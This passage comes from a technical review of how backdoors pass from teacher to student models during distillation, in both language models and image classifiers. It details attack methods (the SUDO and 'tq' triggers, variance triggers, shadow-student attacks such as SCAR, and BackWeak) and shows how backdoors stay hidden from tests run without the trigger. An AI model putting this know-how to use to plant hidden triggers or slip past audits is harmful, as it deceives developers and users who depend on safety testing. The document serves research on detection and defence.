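| "Sorry" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −2.94 | +0.28 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | +2.94 | −0.28 |

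The average log-ratio is 0.95 × (−2.94) + 0.05 × 2.94, or about −2.65. The gradient for "Sure" is −0.05 × (2.94 + 2.65), or −0.28. One step of size 1 on the logits raises the student's probability of "Sure" from 5% to about 8.4%. The student already matches the teacher on the clean prompt, so the gradient there is zero and does not directly counteract the change.

The factor Q(v) makes this push weak when the student gives the token a very low probability. If the student gave "Sure" a probability of 0.1%, the gradient would be about −0.006, nearly 50 times smaller. Forward KL doesn't have this weakness because its gradient is Q(v) − P₁(v), which is −0.90 for "Sure" in the original example. This supports the view that reverse KL is not itself the reason for the strong on-policy results.

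A weak initial push may also explain why the backdoor can appear late in training. Luo and colleagues trained a 3B student with a 3B teacher and just 10 triggered prompts. The ASR was 2.4% after eight epochs, 44.7% after twelve and about 67% after sixteen. During the first eight epochs, the student's preferred tokens on triggered prompts gradually became more like the teacher's, although its ASR barely changed.

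The student in that experiment compared its 16 most probable tokens with the teacher's at each position. When Luo and colleagues instead used only the token the student had written, which takes less compute, the ASR after twelve epochs was 1.9%. This delayed the backdoor but didn't block it, since the ASR reached 67.2% over the same period with 30 triggered prompts.

The students looked safer on ordinary tests. Before distillation, the 3B student complied with 33.0% of harmful requests without a trigger. After eight epochs with 30 triggered prompts, it complied with 3.5% of harmful requests without the trigger, but with 66.1% when "SUDO" was present. A developer who tested only requests without the trigger would conclude that distillation had worked well.

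### Testing what the student learns from

Fu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor spreads because the teacher's approval reinforces harmful responses that the student occasionally writes by chance. They removed every harmful response before the teacher scored the rest, and the ASR still rose with trigger exposure, much as it had before.

A teacher's preference for a harmful response can still influence the student after harmful text is filtered out of the student's responses, because the loss covers every token in the vocabulary. In the two-token example, if the student writes "Sorry", the filter keeps the response because it is a harmless refusal, but the teacher's 95% probability for "Sure" still affects the student.

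Filtering was equally ineffective for a behaviour without a trigger. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained students on-policy with teachers that gave bad advice and other misaligned answers on all kinds of prompts. They discarded the 15% to 20% of student responses that a filter judged misaligned, but the students became as misaligned as those trained without the filter.

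In two further experiments, Fu and colleagues changed the teacher's probabilities instead of the text. For each pair of triggered and clean prompts, they calculated the average and the difference of the two sets of log-probabilities.

- In "Removed", the student received the average for both prompts, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the two-token example, this means 50% for each token whether or not the trigger is present.
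- In "Misdirected", the differences kept their full size, but half of the pairs had them swapped. The clean prompt then came with the teacher's triggered probabilities, and the triggered prompt with its clean ones.

"Removed" brought the gap between ASR and FTR close to zero in all four pairs of models. "Misdirected" also weakened it and in some cases made it negative, meaning that students showed the target behaviour more often without the trigger. Evidently, large shifts in the teacher's probabilities teach the student to treat triggered prompts differently only if they consistently accompany the trigger. The gap is the right measure here because averaging also changes what the student learns on clean prompts, as the 50% in the example shows.

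### Why the results for sampled text differ

After sequence distillation, students refused an average of 1.7% of triggered prompts in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, while Fu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 56.7%. The experiments used different models and target behaviours, but the most important difference is probably the corpus. Mansurov and colleagues added no triggered prompts, whereas Fu and colleagues put the trigger in about 190 of 9,600 prompts (2%). Fu and colleagues' teachers showed the target behaviour on at least 85% of triggered inputs. The student's training text therefore probably contained at least 160 examples of the trigger followed by a harmful answer, which amounts to ordinary data poisoning with answers written by the teacher.

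This also helps explain why the advantage of logits over text was large in one study and small in the other. With no triggered prompts, the text contained almost no evidence of the backdoor, and logit distillation on Dolly raised triggered refusals from 1.3% to 31.0%. At 2% exposure, the behaviour was already visible in the text, and forward KL on the logits raised the ASR only from 56.7% to 61.7%. Neither study tested this explanation directly by varying exposure while holding the teacher and the sequence-distillation procedure fixed.

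A behaviour that needs no trigger doesn't depend on such exposure, because any prompt can reveal some sign of it. Askin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B students on ordinary prompts after filtering visibly misaligned answers out of the teacher's text. The students gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time after training on text, 67.2% after on-policy training and 71.5% after training on the teacher's full probabilities, while the original model did so 6.7% of the time. Mansurov and colleagues likewise found that knowledge of benchmark questions passed through text that carried none of their refusal backdoors.

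In sequence distillation with triggered prompts, the harmful answers are in the training data, where a filter might find them. In on-policy distillation, the saved responses may all be harmless, and the evidence is in token probabilities that most developers would have no reason to examine.

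## Distillation inputs that contain or imitate the trigger

Developers who lack clean inputs, often because the original data are private, can use data-free distillation, which trains the student on generated or unrelated images. Backdoors transfer much more easily this way than with clean inputs. Hong and colleagues distilled their ten poisoned CIFAR-10 teachers with three data-free methods. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten backdoors reached the student with an ASR above 90%, whereas none had exceeded 17.8% with clean photographs.

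### Generated images

One of the three methods, Zero-Shot Knowledge Transfer (ZSKT), trains a generator alongside the student. The generator learns to produce images x on which the teacher T and the student S disagree, so it maximises the average of

KL(T(x)‖S(x))

The student then trains on these images to minimise the same quantity, and the two steps alternate. This is efficient because the student keeps training on images it still gets wrong.

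A trigger causes this kind of disagreement. Suppose the student matches the teacher on clean stop signs, so the divergence there is close to zero. In the earlier three-class example, adding the attacker's sticker raises it to about 4.4, because the teacher switches to "speed limit" and the student doesn't. The generator has no information about the sticker, but the gradient steps that increase the divergence may lead it to draw something similar. If it does, the student trains on the teacher's "speed limit" probabilities for that image, the term missing from the loss on clean inputs.

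Hong and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but their attempt to confirm it was inconclusive. The generated images don't visibly contain the triggers. The team also trained a simple classifier to predict from the teacher's logits whether an image had a trigger, but its results on generated images showed no clear pattern.

It is also hard to predict which backdoors will transfer. With ZSKT, the ASR was 96.9% for a small grid, 96.8% for a 3-by-3 square and 93.9% for a watermark, but 0.0% for a faint wave pattern and 0.3% for one nearly invisible change. Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers transfer poorly when they spread over the whole image, although the watermark is spread out too. With a deeper teacher, the grid's ASR fell to 4.6%. On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, every backdoor they tried transferred.

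Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, found similarly erratic results with another method that generates images to maximise disagreement. Across a range of triggers, the ASR averaged 50% and reached 98%. Their own defence starts the student as a copy of the teacher. If they did the same in this comparison, some of these students may have kept a backdoor copied from the teacher before distillation began.

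### Unrelated images

Another of Hong and colleagues' methods makes its inputs without a generator, by cutting 10,000 patches from a single large picture and mixing them at random. It then trains the student on the teacher's outputs for them. The attacker has no influence over these inputs, yet the student's ASR was 99.6% with the grid trigger and 100% with the watermark.

The backdoor must therefore have come through the teacher's soft labels, as with the smudged stop signs. A patch of an unrelated picture doesn't clearly belong to any class, so the teacher classifies it with low confidence, and a slight resemblance to the trigger could noticeably change the probabilities. The classifier trained on the teacher's logits gives some support for this. The number of patches it flagged as triggered was three to four times as high for the watermark teacher as for a teacher whose backdoor had failed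 to transfer. The watermark looks rather like random noise, so mixed-up patches could easily resemble it. But this comparison covers only two backdoors.

### Defences that need no clean data

Hong and colleagues' defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD, has two parts. The first tries to reduce the influence of trigger-like images. An image classifier of this kind processes an image in many parallel channels. Ordinary recognition draws on a large number of them, whereas a backdoor tends to depend strongly on a few. If a developer randomly reorders the channels in the teacher's last layers, its predictions on ordinary images mostly fall apart, but its response to a trigger often survives. With T̃ for the shuffled copy, each image gets the score

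s(x) = log KL(T̃(x)‖T(x))

A low score means shuffling barely changed the output, which is suspicious. In one test, a triggered image scored lower than a clean one in 98.4% of random pairs.

When a generator supplies the images, the defence adds a term to the generator's objective that discourages images with low scores. Unrelated images are fixed in advance, so the defence gives the suspicious ones less weight in the student's loss. Some shuffles don't expose the backdoor, and the developer has no known triggered images to test them on. The defence therefore tries up to eight shuffles to find one that gives an unusually large group of images very low scores.

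The second part, self-retrospection, treats the student near the end of training. It searches for one small pattern δ that changes the student's outputs as much as possible when added to many different images, then trains the student to ignore it. With θ for the student's weights, this is

min over θ, max over δ, of the average KL(S(x)‖S(x + δ))

A working trigger has a large effect on almost any image, so the search has a good chance of finding something like it.

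| Inputs | Trigger | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT | Grid | 96.9% | 0.7% | 71.9% | 68.3% |
| ZSKT | 3-by-3 square | 96.8% | 33.3% | 80.9% | 71.7% |
| ZSKT | Watermark | 93.9% | 22.5% | 82.7% | 78.2% |
| Patches | Grid | 99.6% | 14.5% | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| Patches | Watermark | 100% | 21.8% | 82.3% | 62.3% |

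The defence greatly weakened every backdoor in the table, but an ASR of 20% or 30% is still useful to an attacker who can try several times. Accuracy fell by anywhere from under 2 points to 20. When Hong and colleagues tested the parts separately, without selecting shuffles, shuffling alone reduced the grid's ASR to 0.3%, while self-retrospection alone left it at 76.2%. For the watermark, neither part alone brought the ASR below 44%, but both together reduced it to 22.5%. They did not test attacks designed to evade this defence, and a backdoor designed to use many channels might get past the shuffling test.

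Yan and colleagues' defence counters the backdoor throughout training. One generator produces images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ, and another produces small patches that change the student's output. The student is trained to match the teacher on the images and ignore the patches. Across nine CIFAR-10 backdoors, the defence lowered the average ASR from 87.3% to 1.6% and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Pasting a BadNets trigger onto each image nine times can reactivate a backdoor that other repairs have only weakened, but the ASR stayed below 2% in this test.

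These results are better than Hong and colleagues', but the task was easier in one respect. The student started as a copy of the teacher, with the same size and accuracy, whereas Hong and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch. Yan and colleagues also assume that the change a trigger makes to an image is far smaller than the difference between two classes. They note that this may not hold for face recognition, where classes can be very similar, but on a face dataset their defence still reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to 6.5% for one trigger and 0.01% for another.

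### Poisoned images and a clean teacher

Ma and colleagues showed that choosing a trustworthy teacher isn't enough if an attacker can add images to the distillation data. As described earlier, they alter pictures of deer until a clean teacher sees frogs, then add a patch. The student's loss is

(1 − λ) × cross-entropy with the label + λ × KL divergence from the teacher

At a temperature of 1, this loss is smallest when the student gives each class λ times the teacher's probability, plus an extra 1 − λ for the labelled class. Suppose an attacker only adds the patch to a picture of a deer and labels it "frog", and the teacher gives 90% to "deer" and 2% to "frog". At λ = 0.5, the student's best answer is 51% "frog" and 45% "deer", so it learns the attacker's answer. At λ = 0.8, "frog" drops to about 22% and "deer" rises to 72%. If the attacker first alters the picture so that the teacher gives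 90% to "frog", the student's best answer is at least 90% "frog" for any λ.

The experiments used a temperature of 5, so the tipping point would differ, but the pattern was the same. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) of the ordinary poisoning attack fell from nearly 100% at λ = 0 to almost zero at λ = 1, while that of the new attack stayed above roughly 80% throughout. The test images were deer images altered only by adding the patch, so the students had learned to respond to the patch itself.

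The attack success rate (ASR) depended on how the attacker altered the images. With projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels towards the target class, the ASR was 99%, compared with 3% to 4% for students distilled on clean data. With the Carlini-Wagner method, it was only 13% at λ = 0.5. Ma and colleagues think that some alterations are easier to learn than the patch, so the student responds to the alteration and does not respond to the patch alone.

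The main experiments poisoned as many images as there were deer in the training set. When Ma and colleagues instead replaced 10% of the deer, about 500 of the 50,000 training images, the ASR was still around 75%. The attack also worked on ImageNet photographs, where an image generator blended Chihuahuas into Egyptian cats. One student distilled on these images labelled 98% of patched Chihuahuas as Egyptian cats. A student of the same kind did so 39% of the time after clean distillation, so the patch caused many of these errors even without poisoning.

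The attacker needs access to the teacher because projected gradient descent uses the teacher's gradients and each finished image must pass a check against the teacher's predictions. Ma and colleagues don't test whether a similar model would work instead. They suggest rejecting images whose predicted class changes under small transformations and looking for groups of similar images that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class, but they leave testing both to future work.

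Triggered images could also come from a generator that the developer downloads. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned image generators so that their pictures of one class contained a trigger. Classifiers trained on these pictures had ASRs from about 60% to nearly 100% on CIFAR-10. The experiments didn't involve distillation, but the pictures did show the target class, so a clean teacher would presumably have agreed with their labels.

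### One rare string in two places

Sumit and colleagues did the most detailed study of a language-model distillation corpus that contains the trigger. They asked whether a student that refuses when the input contains "tq" has inherited the teacher's backdoor, learned its own version from the triggered examples, or learned to refuse odd strings in general. The last possibility is a concern because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger also activated backdoors in 7B Llama and Qwen models.

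Qwen2.5-3B was distilled into a 0.5B student, and Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B were each distilled into a 1B student. Some teachers learned the backdoor with the trigger "tq" at a random word boundary, and others with it appended to the instruction. Each combination of model family and trigger placement had three teachers, for a total of 18 teacher-student pairs. The transfer corpus had 3,000 instructions from Dolly, 150 of which contained the trigger, placed the same way as in the teacher's training. Students trained on the teacher's text and its token probabilities, weighted equally.

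Each model then answered 120 new instructions in eight versions: one with "tq", one without any added string, and six with the control strings "zx", "qv", "vk", "jx", "wz" and "zq". It answered every version eight times. Selectivity is

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6

where A is the rate of refusal with the trigger and C₁ to C₆ are the rates with the six controls. Qwen teachers trained with random placement refused 96% of the time with "tq" and 51% with a control, so their selectivity was 45 points. Their students refused 16% and 19% of the time, for a selectivity of −3. The change was therefore −48 points. These students still refused slightly more often with "tq" than without any added string (12%), so a test without controls might have suggested that they had a weak backdoor.

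| Family and placement | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, controls | Student, trigger | Student, controls | Selectivity, teacher to student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 45.0 to −2.6 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 61.2 to 19.0 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% | 85.8 to 53.7 |
| Qwen, appended | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% | 0.5 to 51.3 |
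| Llama, appended | 100% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% | 29.4 to 91.0 |
| Gemma, appended | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% | 86.6 to 80.5 |

With random placement, selectivity fell in all nine pairs. In Qwen, it fell because the backdoor mostly failed to transfer. In Gemma, the backdoor transferred, but the students also refused more often on the controls, so their backdoor was less precise than the teacher's.

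When the distillation inputs ended with the trigger, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teachers had learned to refuse after almost any two stray letters at the end of a prompt, but their students did so less than half the time. Gemma's teachers were already selective, and distillation changed little.

Measured selectivity can depend heavily on the choice of control sentences. Sumit and colleagues also gave Qwen a longer trigger, "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." The teachers' selectivity was only 17 points against control sentences about outside circumstances, such as meeting rooms or the weather, but 93 points against sentences about the reply, such as a request for a concise answer. These teachers evidently responded to sentences about outside circumstances in general, which a test using only controls about the reply would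 have missed.

### Students without the teacher

Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without the teacher, to find out what the teacher contributed. These students learned from Dolly's human-written answers to the clean prompts and from the planted refusal on the 150 triggered prompts.

Having a teacher barely strengthened an appended backdoor in Llama and Gemma students. The Llama students reached a selectivity of 88.6 points without a teacher and 91.0 with one, and the Gemma students reached 77.1 and 80.5. Llama students distilled from three teachers with selectivities from 9 to 61 points all reached about 91, because they learned the backdoor from the examples regardless of the teacher's version of it.

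Qwen's students, by contrast, had a selectivity of 1.3 points without a teacher and 51.3 with one. This may be because Qwen's student model was the smallest, but the three families also differ in their original training and in how much smaller the student is than the teacher. The teacher also raised selectivity for randomly placed triggers, by 16 points in Llama and 44 in Gemma. A randomly placed trigger is probably harder to learn from examples alone because it appears in 150 different contexts, while an appended trigger always appears in the same position.

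A third set of students learned from the teacher's text without its probabilities. For Qwen's appended trigger, they refused 62% of the time when the prompt contained "tq", compared with about 10% without a teacher and 95% with full distillation. The gap between 62% and 10% is surprising, because the responses to the triggered prompts were the same planted refusal with or without the teacher, and only the 2,850 ordinary answers differed.

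Sumit and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers are easier for the student to imitate than human ones, which leaves the student more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. The training loss was indeed much lower on the teacher's text. Alternatively, the teacher's ordinary answers may contain faint traces of the backdoor that help the student learn it only when triggered examples are also present. Training a student on clean answers from the model before it was backdoored would help distinguish these explanations.

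The students without a teacher represent the case where an attacker can write both prompts and responses. If the attacker controls only the prompts and the developer uses a clean teacher, the teacher will probably answer the instruction and ignore the stray "tq". Ma and colleagues had to alter their images to get around this problem.

### Where the trigger works

A backdoor's success can depend on where the trigger appears in the text. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) trained a sentiment classifier with the trigger at the end of the text. The attack success rate was 99.2% when the trigger was again at the end and 35.2% when it was at a random position. By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that position made little difference in its models.

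Sumit and colleagues tested each model with "tq" both inside the instruction and at the end. The table shows how often Llama and Gemma models refused after training with an appended trigger.

| Model | "tq" inside the instruction | "tq" at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 8.5% | 98.9% |
| Llama student | 9.6% | 86.6% |
| Llama student without a teacher | 8.5% | 77.9% |
| Gemma teacher | 72.4% | 97.7% |
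| Gemma student | 12.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemma student without a teacher | 11.9% | 77.8% |

The Gemma teachers usually refused wherever the trigger appeared in an instruction, but their students did so only when it was at the end, as it had been in the transfer corpus. An evaluator who found that "tq" worked mid-instruction on the teacher, and tested the student the same way, could easily and wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

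### How many triggered prompts it takes

With 60 triggered prompts out of 3,000, the Qwen students refused about equally often on an appended "tq" and on the controls (7.0% and 6.3%). With 150, they refused 95.0% of the time on "tq", so the threshold for this student lies between 60 and 150. Doubling the number to 300 raised the refusal rate only to 97.9%. For randomly placed triggers, selectivity stayed near zero at every number of triggered prompts tested.

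The corpus size was fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the number of triggered prompts or their share of the corpus matters. In ordinary data poisoning, the number seems to matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. If distillation works the same way, 150 triggered prompts might be enough in a corpus of 300,000, where they would make up 0.05%. The threshold will also depend on the method, since Fu and colleagues transferred backdoors on-policy with about 50 triggered prompts.

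With no triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.4 points of zero for every family and placement, and no group of students refused more than 2.4% of prompts containing "tq". This agrees with the usual finding that a rare trigger doesn't transfer through a clean corpus. But Sumit and colleagues counted a refusal only if the response began with the exact tokens of the planted sentence. The results of Mansurov and colleagues showed that exact matching can miss refusals that are worded differently, so the zero-exposure students may have inherited a tendency to refuse that this test could not detect.

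The same scoring rule could affect the other results, especially if some students rephrase the refusal more than others. Sumit and colleagues repeated the analysis ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation, and the results barely changed, but this scoring also misses paraphrases. The study also tests only one rare string and one target behaviour. It doesn't test near misses such as "TQ", so even the most selective students might respond to small variations of the trigger.

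### Auditing a distilled model

Sumit and colleagues recommend three steps for an audit:

1. Give teacher and student the same inputs with the trigger, with control strings and with neither.
2. Test the trigger in more than one position.
3. Train another student on the same corpus without the teacher.

The third step shows whether the corpus alone is enough to create the backdoor. If it is, the developer has to find and remove the triggered examples, because replacing the teacher while keeping the poisoned responses won't prevent the backdoor.

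All three steps require the auditor to have a suspected trigger already, so they suit a researcher who planted the backdoor or a developer who has found a strange string in the corpus and wants to know what it does. A developer without a suspected trigger can still search the prompts for unusual strings that recur, but a trigger made of common words or a natural-sounding sentence would be much harder to spot than "tq".

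## Attacks on image classifiers built to survive distillation

Distillation on generated images, unrelated patches or poisoned images can transfer a backdoor to the student. If the developer uses ordinary clean photographs instead, an attacker who controls only the teacher must transfer the backdoor through the teacher's outputs on those photographs.

A backdoor can survive distillation if its trigger already appears in some clean photographs, because the teacher then assigns those photographs to the target class during distillation. It can also survive by slightly changing the teacher's probabilities on ordinary photographs, as in the smudged stop sign example. A trigger may also fool the student without any backdoor being transferred, if the pattern would fool any model trained for the same task. Published evaluations of these attacks don't always rule this out, so some of the reported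 success rates are hard to interpret.

### A trigger that clean photographs already contain

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, chose the variance of an image as their trigger. They convert the image to greyscale and compute

S(x) = Σ (g − ḡ)² / (n − 1)

where g runs over the n pixel values and ḡ is their mean. High-contrast photographs, such as a dark ship against a bright sky, have a high variance.

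In one version of the attack, the attacker gives the target label to the 1% of training images with the highest variance. The teacher learns to predict the target class for any high-variance image, so the attacker can activate the backdoor by raising an image's contrast. Another version keeps the labels correct but alters some training images so that high variance predicts the target class. In both versions, the attacker must be able to poison part of the teacher's training data but needs no knowledge of the teacher or the student and no access to the distillation images.

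Liu and colleagues distilled their CIFAR-10 teachers in four ways: into a student with the same architecture, into one with a different architecture, on a different image collection (CINIC-10), and for a slightly different task. When the poisoned images had changed labels, INK's attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7% in the teacher and 99.0% to 99.8% in the students. When they kept their correct labels, it was 98.9% in the teacher and 94.3% to 98.8% in the students. Four earlier attacks reached ASRs of 78.6% to 99.0% in their teachers but at most 3.5% in any student. On the GTSRB traffic signs, INK's lowest student ASR was 85.3%.

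These results are consistent with the finding that distillation on clean inputs usually loses the backdoor, because some of the clean inputs here contain the trigger. If the distillation photographs resemble the teacher's training data, about 1% of them exceed the variance threshold, and the teacher gives them the target label. A corpus of 50,000 photographs would then contain about 500 poisoned examples, even though the attacker never altered it.

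The backdoor must also be triggered accidentally, since an unmodified high-contrast photograph gets the target label too. A developer who has correct labels for the distillation images could notice that the teacher's mistakes cluster among the high-contrast ones. Training the student partly on the correct labels should also weaken the backdoor, much as a clean teacher's soft labels weakened ordinary poisoning in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

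Liu and colleagues offer a proof that variance has a similar distribution in different datasets, but they assume that the pixels of an image are independent. If they were, the variances of 32-by-32-pixel images would typically differ from their average by only about 4%, and hardly any image would have a variance far from the average. The CINIC-10 result is better evidence that the trigger carries over to other photographs, although CINIC-10 includes the CIFAR-10 images.

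### Simulating the developer's student

Ge and colleagues introduced the first backdoor designed to survive distillation, the Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attack (ADBA), in 2021. The attacker can't observe the developer's student, so they train a stand-in, called a shadow student, on the teacher's outputs. They then optimise the trigger to produce the target class in both the teacher and the shadow student, hoping that real students will respond the same way. ADBA requires full control over the teacher's training. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) says it also assumes that the attacker and developer use the same dataset.

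ADBA's code isn't public, so Wang and Zhao reimplemented it. They gave the attacker half of the CIFAR-10 training images and used the other half to distil three small networks with each of three methods: logit distillation, feature distillation, and relation-based distillation, which matches how the teacher's outputs for different images relate to one another. The ASR was 97.6% in the teacher and 89.8% to 96.8% in the nine students.

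However, the teacher's accuracy was only 73.8%, compared with 90.6% for a clean teacher. The test may have contributed to the gap, because Wang and Zhao limited the trigger to fainter changes than any in the original ADBA experiments and didn't let the attacker use the developer's images.

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (NeurIPS 2025) describes SCAR, an attack that aims to make the teacher classify triggered images correctly while students distilled from it misclassify them. A developer who tested the teacher with the actual trigger would then find nothing wrong.

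The attacker trains the teacher T to minimise the average of

L(T(x), y) + L(T(x + δ), y) + L(S\*(x), y) + L(S\*(x + δ), t)

where L is the cross-entropy loss, y the correct label, δ the trigger and t the target. S\* is the shadow student that results from minimising

L(S(x), y) + KL(T(x)‖S(x))

on clean images. The terms with T require the teacher to be correct with and without the trigger. The terms with S\* require its student to be correct on clean images and to give the target on triggered ones.

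This is a two-level problem, because the teacher affects the student's terms only through the student's training. For every change to the teacher, the attacker has to estimate how a student distilled from it would change. The calculation took about 21 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and 59 hours for a 50-class subset of ImageNet. To simplify the problem, the attacker first optimises a faint trigger pattern until a clean teacher and a clean student both tend to predict the target class when it is present, and then keeps that trigger fixed.

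The attacker controls the teacher's training but doesn't know which student or distillation method the developer will use. In its main tests, *Taught Well Learned Ill* distils a ResNet-50 teacher into three smaller networks, using the same three kinds of method as the ADBA test. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 1.5% in the teacher and 77.3% to 99.9% in the students. On the ImageNet subset, it was 2.1% in the teacher and 53.0% to 92.0% in the students. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for small patterns that make a model assign images to one class, failed to identify the target class in any of three CIFAR-10 teachers, so students may have a working backdoor even if their teacher tests clean.

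The team also tested the attack with parts removed or replaced. Without the shadow student, the ASR in CIFAR-10 students ranged from 5.3% to 83.7%. With a plain white patch in place of the optimised trigger, the ASR never exceeded 2.1%. The attack therefore depends heavily on a trigger that the attacker had already optimised to fool clean models.

### Gentle fine-tuning

Wang and Zhao's own attack, BackWeak, needs no shadow student. The attacker trains a clean teacher, finds a faint pattern that has almost no effect on it, and then fine-tunes the teacher to predict the target class when the pattern is present. Wang and Zhao call a trigger "weak" if adding it raises the share of images that a clean model assigns to the target class by no more than about 10 percentage points. The attacker needs some images similar to the developer's, but not the developer's own, and doesn't need to know which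 student or distillation method the developer will use.

In the same test as ADBA, BackWeak's ASR was almost 100% in the CIFAR-10 teacher, above 89% in eight of the nine students, and 60.8% in the other. On 50 ImageNet classes, the ASR was 99.9% in the teacher and 69.7% to 98.5% in the students. Both teachers' accuracy was less than three points below that of clean teachers.

Transfer depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each fine-tuning step changes the teacher. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for MobileNet-V2 students.

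| Learning rate in fine-tuning | Teacher ASR | Student ASR, logit | Student ASR, feature | Student ASR, relation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in original training | 100% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| One tenth | 100% | 33.5% | 13.4% | 7.9% |
| One hundredth | 99.9% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The backdoor worked almost perfectly in all three teachers, so a teacher's ASR does little to predict whether its backdoor will transfer. Wang and Zhao suggest that with large steps, the teacher learns to recognise the trigger separately from everything else, which leaves its answers to clean images unchanged. They suggest that small steps instead build the backdoor into the features the teacher uses for ordinary recognition, which slightly shifts its probabilities on clean images. A direct check would be to compare the probabilities that the clean and backdoored teachers give the target class on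 the same clean images.

Indirect evidence supports this explanation. With logit distillation, the student's ASR was 97.4% at a temperature of 5 but only 21.1% at a temperature of 1. This makes sense if the student learns the backdoor from the teacher's small probabilities, which a higher temperature makes easier to learn. The ASR also fell to 18.5% when the teacher's soft labels made up 10% of the student's loss instead of half, with correct labels making up the rest.

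That last change didn't reduce accuracy, which was 90.1% with the lower weight and 89.8% with the higher one, so a developer could have used it to weaken this backdoor considerably. But the result suggests that the teacher added little to the student's accuracy. Where a student needs the teacher's help, for instance because correct labels are scarce, relying less on the teacher would probably lower accuracy.

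BackWeak doesn't need an optimised trigger either. With a plain 5-by-5-pixel white square, the students' ASRs were 75.3%, 87.5% and 91.4% for the three distillation methods, although the square had almost no effect on a clean teacher. The square triggers that Hong and colleagues planted by ordinary poisoning never gave a student an ASR above 17.8% after distillation on clean photographs. The networks and training settings differ, but the contrast suggests that how a teacher learns a backdoor can matter as much as the choice of trigger.

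### Triggers that fool clean models

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model misclassify most images it is added to, even if the model has no backdoor. A pattern computed for one model often works on others trained for the same task. Wang and Zhao argue that the triggers of ADBA and SCAR are largely perturbations of this kind. If they are right, the poisoned teacher has little to do with why students respond to these triggers, and students distilled from a trustworthy teacher would be about as vulnerable.

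Testing the trigger on a matching student of a clean teacher, the ASR baseline suggested earlier, would settle the question. Wang and Zhao ran this control for BackWeak and for their version of ADBA. The table shows their results for logit distillation into MobileNet-V2. Its last column shows how much the trigger increases the share of all images that the poisoned teacher's student assigns to the target class.

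| Attack and images | ASR, clean teacher's student | ASR, poisoned teacher's student | Accuracy, poisoned teacher's student | Increase due to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 91.6% | 80.3% | 70.8 points |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 97.5% | 89.8% | 87.8 points |
| ADBA, 50 ImageNet classes | 0.8% | 62.0% | 52.0% | 17.8 points |
| BackWeak, 50 ImageNet classes | 2.5% | 81.4% | 75.7% | 78.5 points |

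On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger worked slightly better on the student distilled from a clean teacher than on the one distilled from the poisoned teacher, so the 91.6% is not evidence that a backdoor transferred. BackWeak's trigger had little effect on clean students, so its high attack success rates show that its backdoor transferred.

In the ADBA result on ImageNet, the student mainly acquired a strong bias towards one class, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. It put 62.0% of triggered images in the target class, but the trigger increased that share by only 17.8 points. The student put about 45% of images there without any trigger, when the correct share is 2%. The 62.0% is easy to misread as a transferred backdoor because the trigger hardly affected the clean student.

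Wang and Zhao also weakened ADBA's trigger in steps on CIFAR-10. As the trigger's effect on a clean teacher fell from 85 points to zero, the student's ASR fell from 91.6% to 6.7%. They conclude that ADBA depends on the adversarial strength of its trigger and not on the simulated distillation. The weakest trigger is poor evidence for this because its ASR was only 8.1% even in the poisoned teacher, so the student had almost no backdoor to inherit.

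Their evidence about SCAR is less direct because they tested OSCAR, a simplified version that trains the teacher to resist the trigger but has no shadow student. With a faint trigger that increased a clean teacher's target predictions by 14 points, the students' ASRs were below 5%. With a much stronger trigger that increased those predictions by 90 points, the ASRs were 84.2% to 88.1%. OSCAR failed completely with BackWeak's weak trigger. OSCAR's strong trigger seems to fool most models trained on these images, except the teacher, because the attacker trained it to resist.

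The full SCAR attack does better. Adding the shadow student raised the ASR from 5.3% to 77.3% for one small network under feature distillation. But the shadow student may help only by steering the attacker towards a kind of resistance to the trigger that the teacher doesn't pass on, which would leave students as vulnerable as clean models. *Taught Well Learned Ill* proposes a compatible explanation, in which distillation on clean images passes on what the teacher uses for ordinary classification but loses some of the information that protects the teacher from the trigger. The paper also compares the trigger to a targeted universal adversarial perturbation.

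The same paper lists an ASR of 0 for every clean model. These figures would rule out this interpretation if they came from tests with SCAR's trigger, but they probably didn't, because ordinary mistakes alone would put a few images into the target class and the attacker had optimised the trigger to fool a clean teacher and its student. Testing SCAR's trigger on students of clean teachers would show how much of the 77.3% to 99.9% is due to the attack on the teacher. Even if the attack contributed nothing, SCAR would still show that a teacher can resist a pattern that fools its students.

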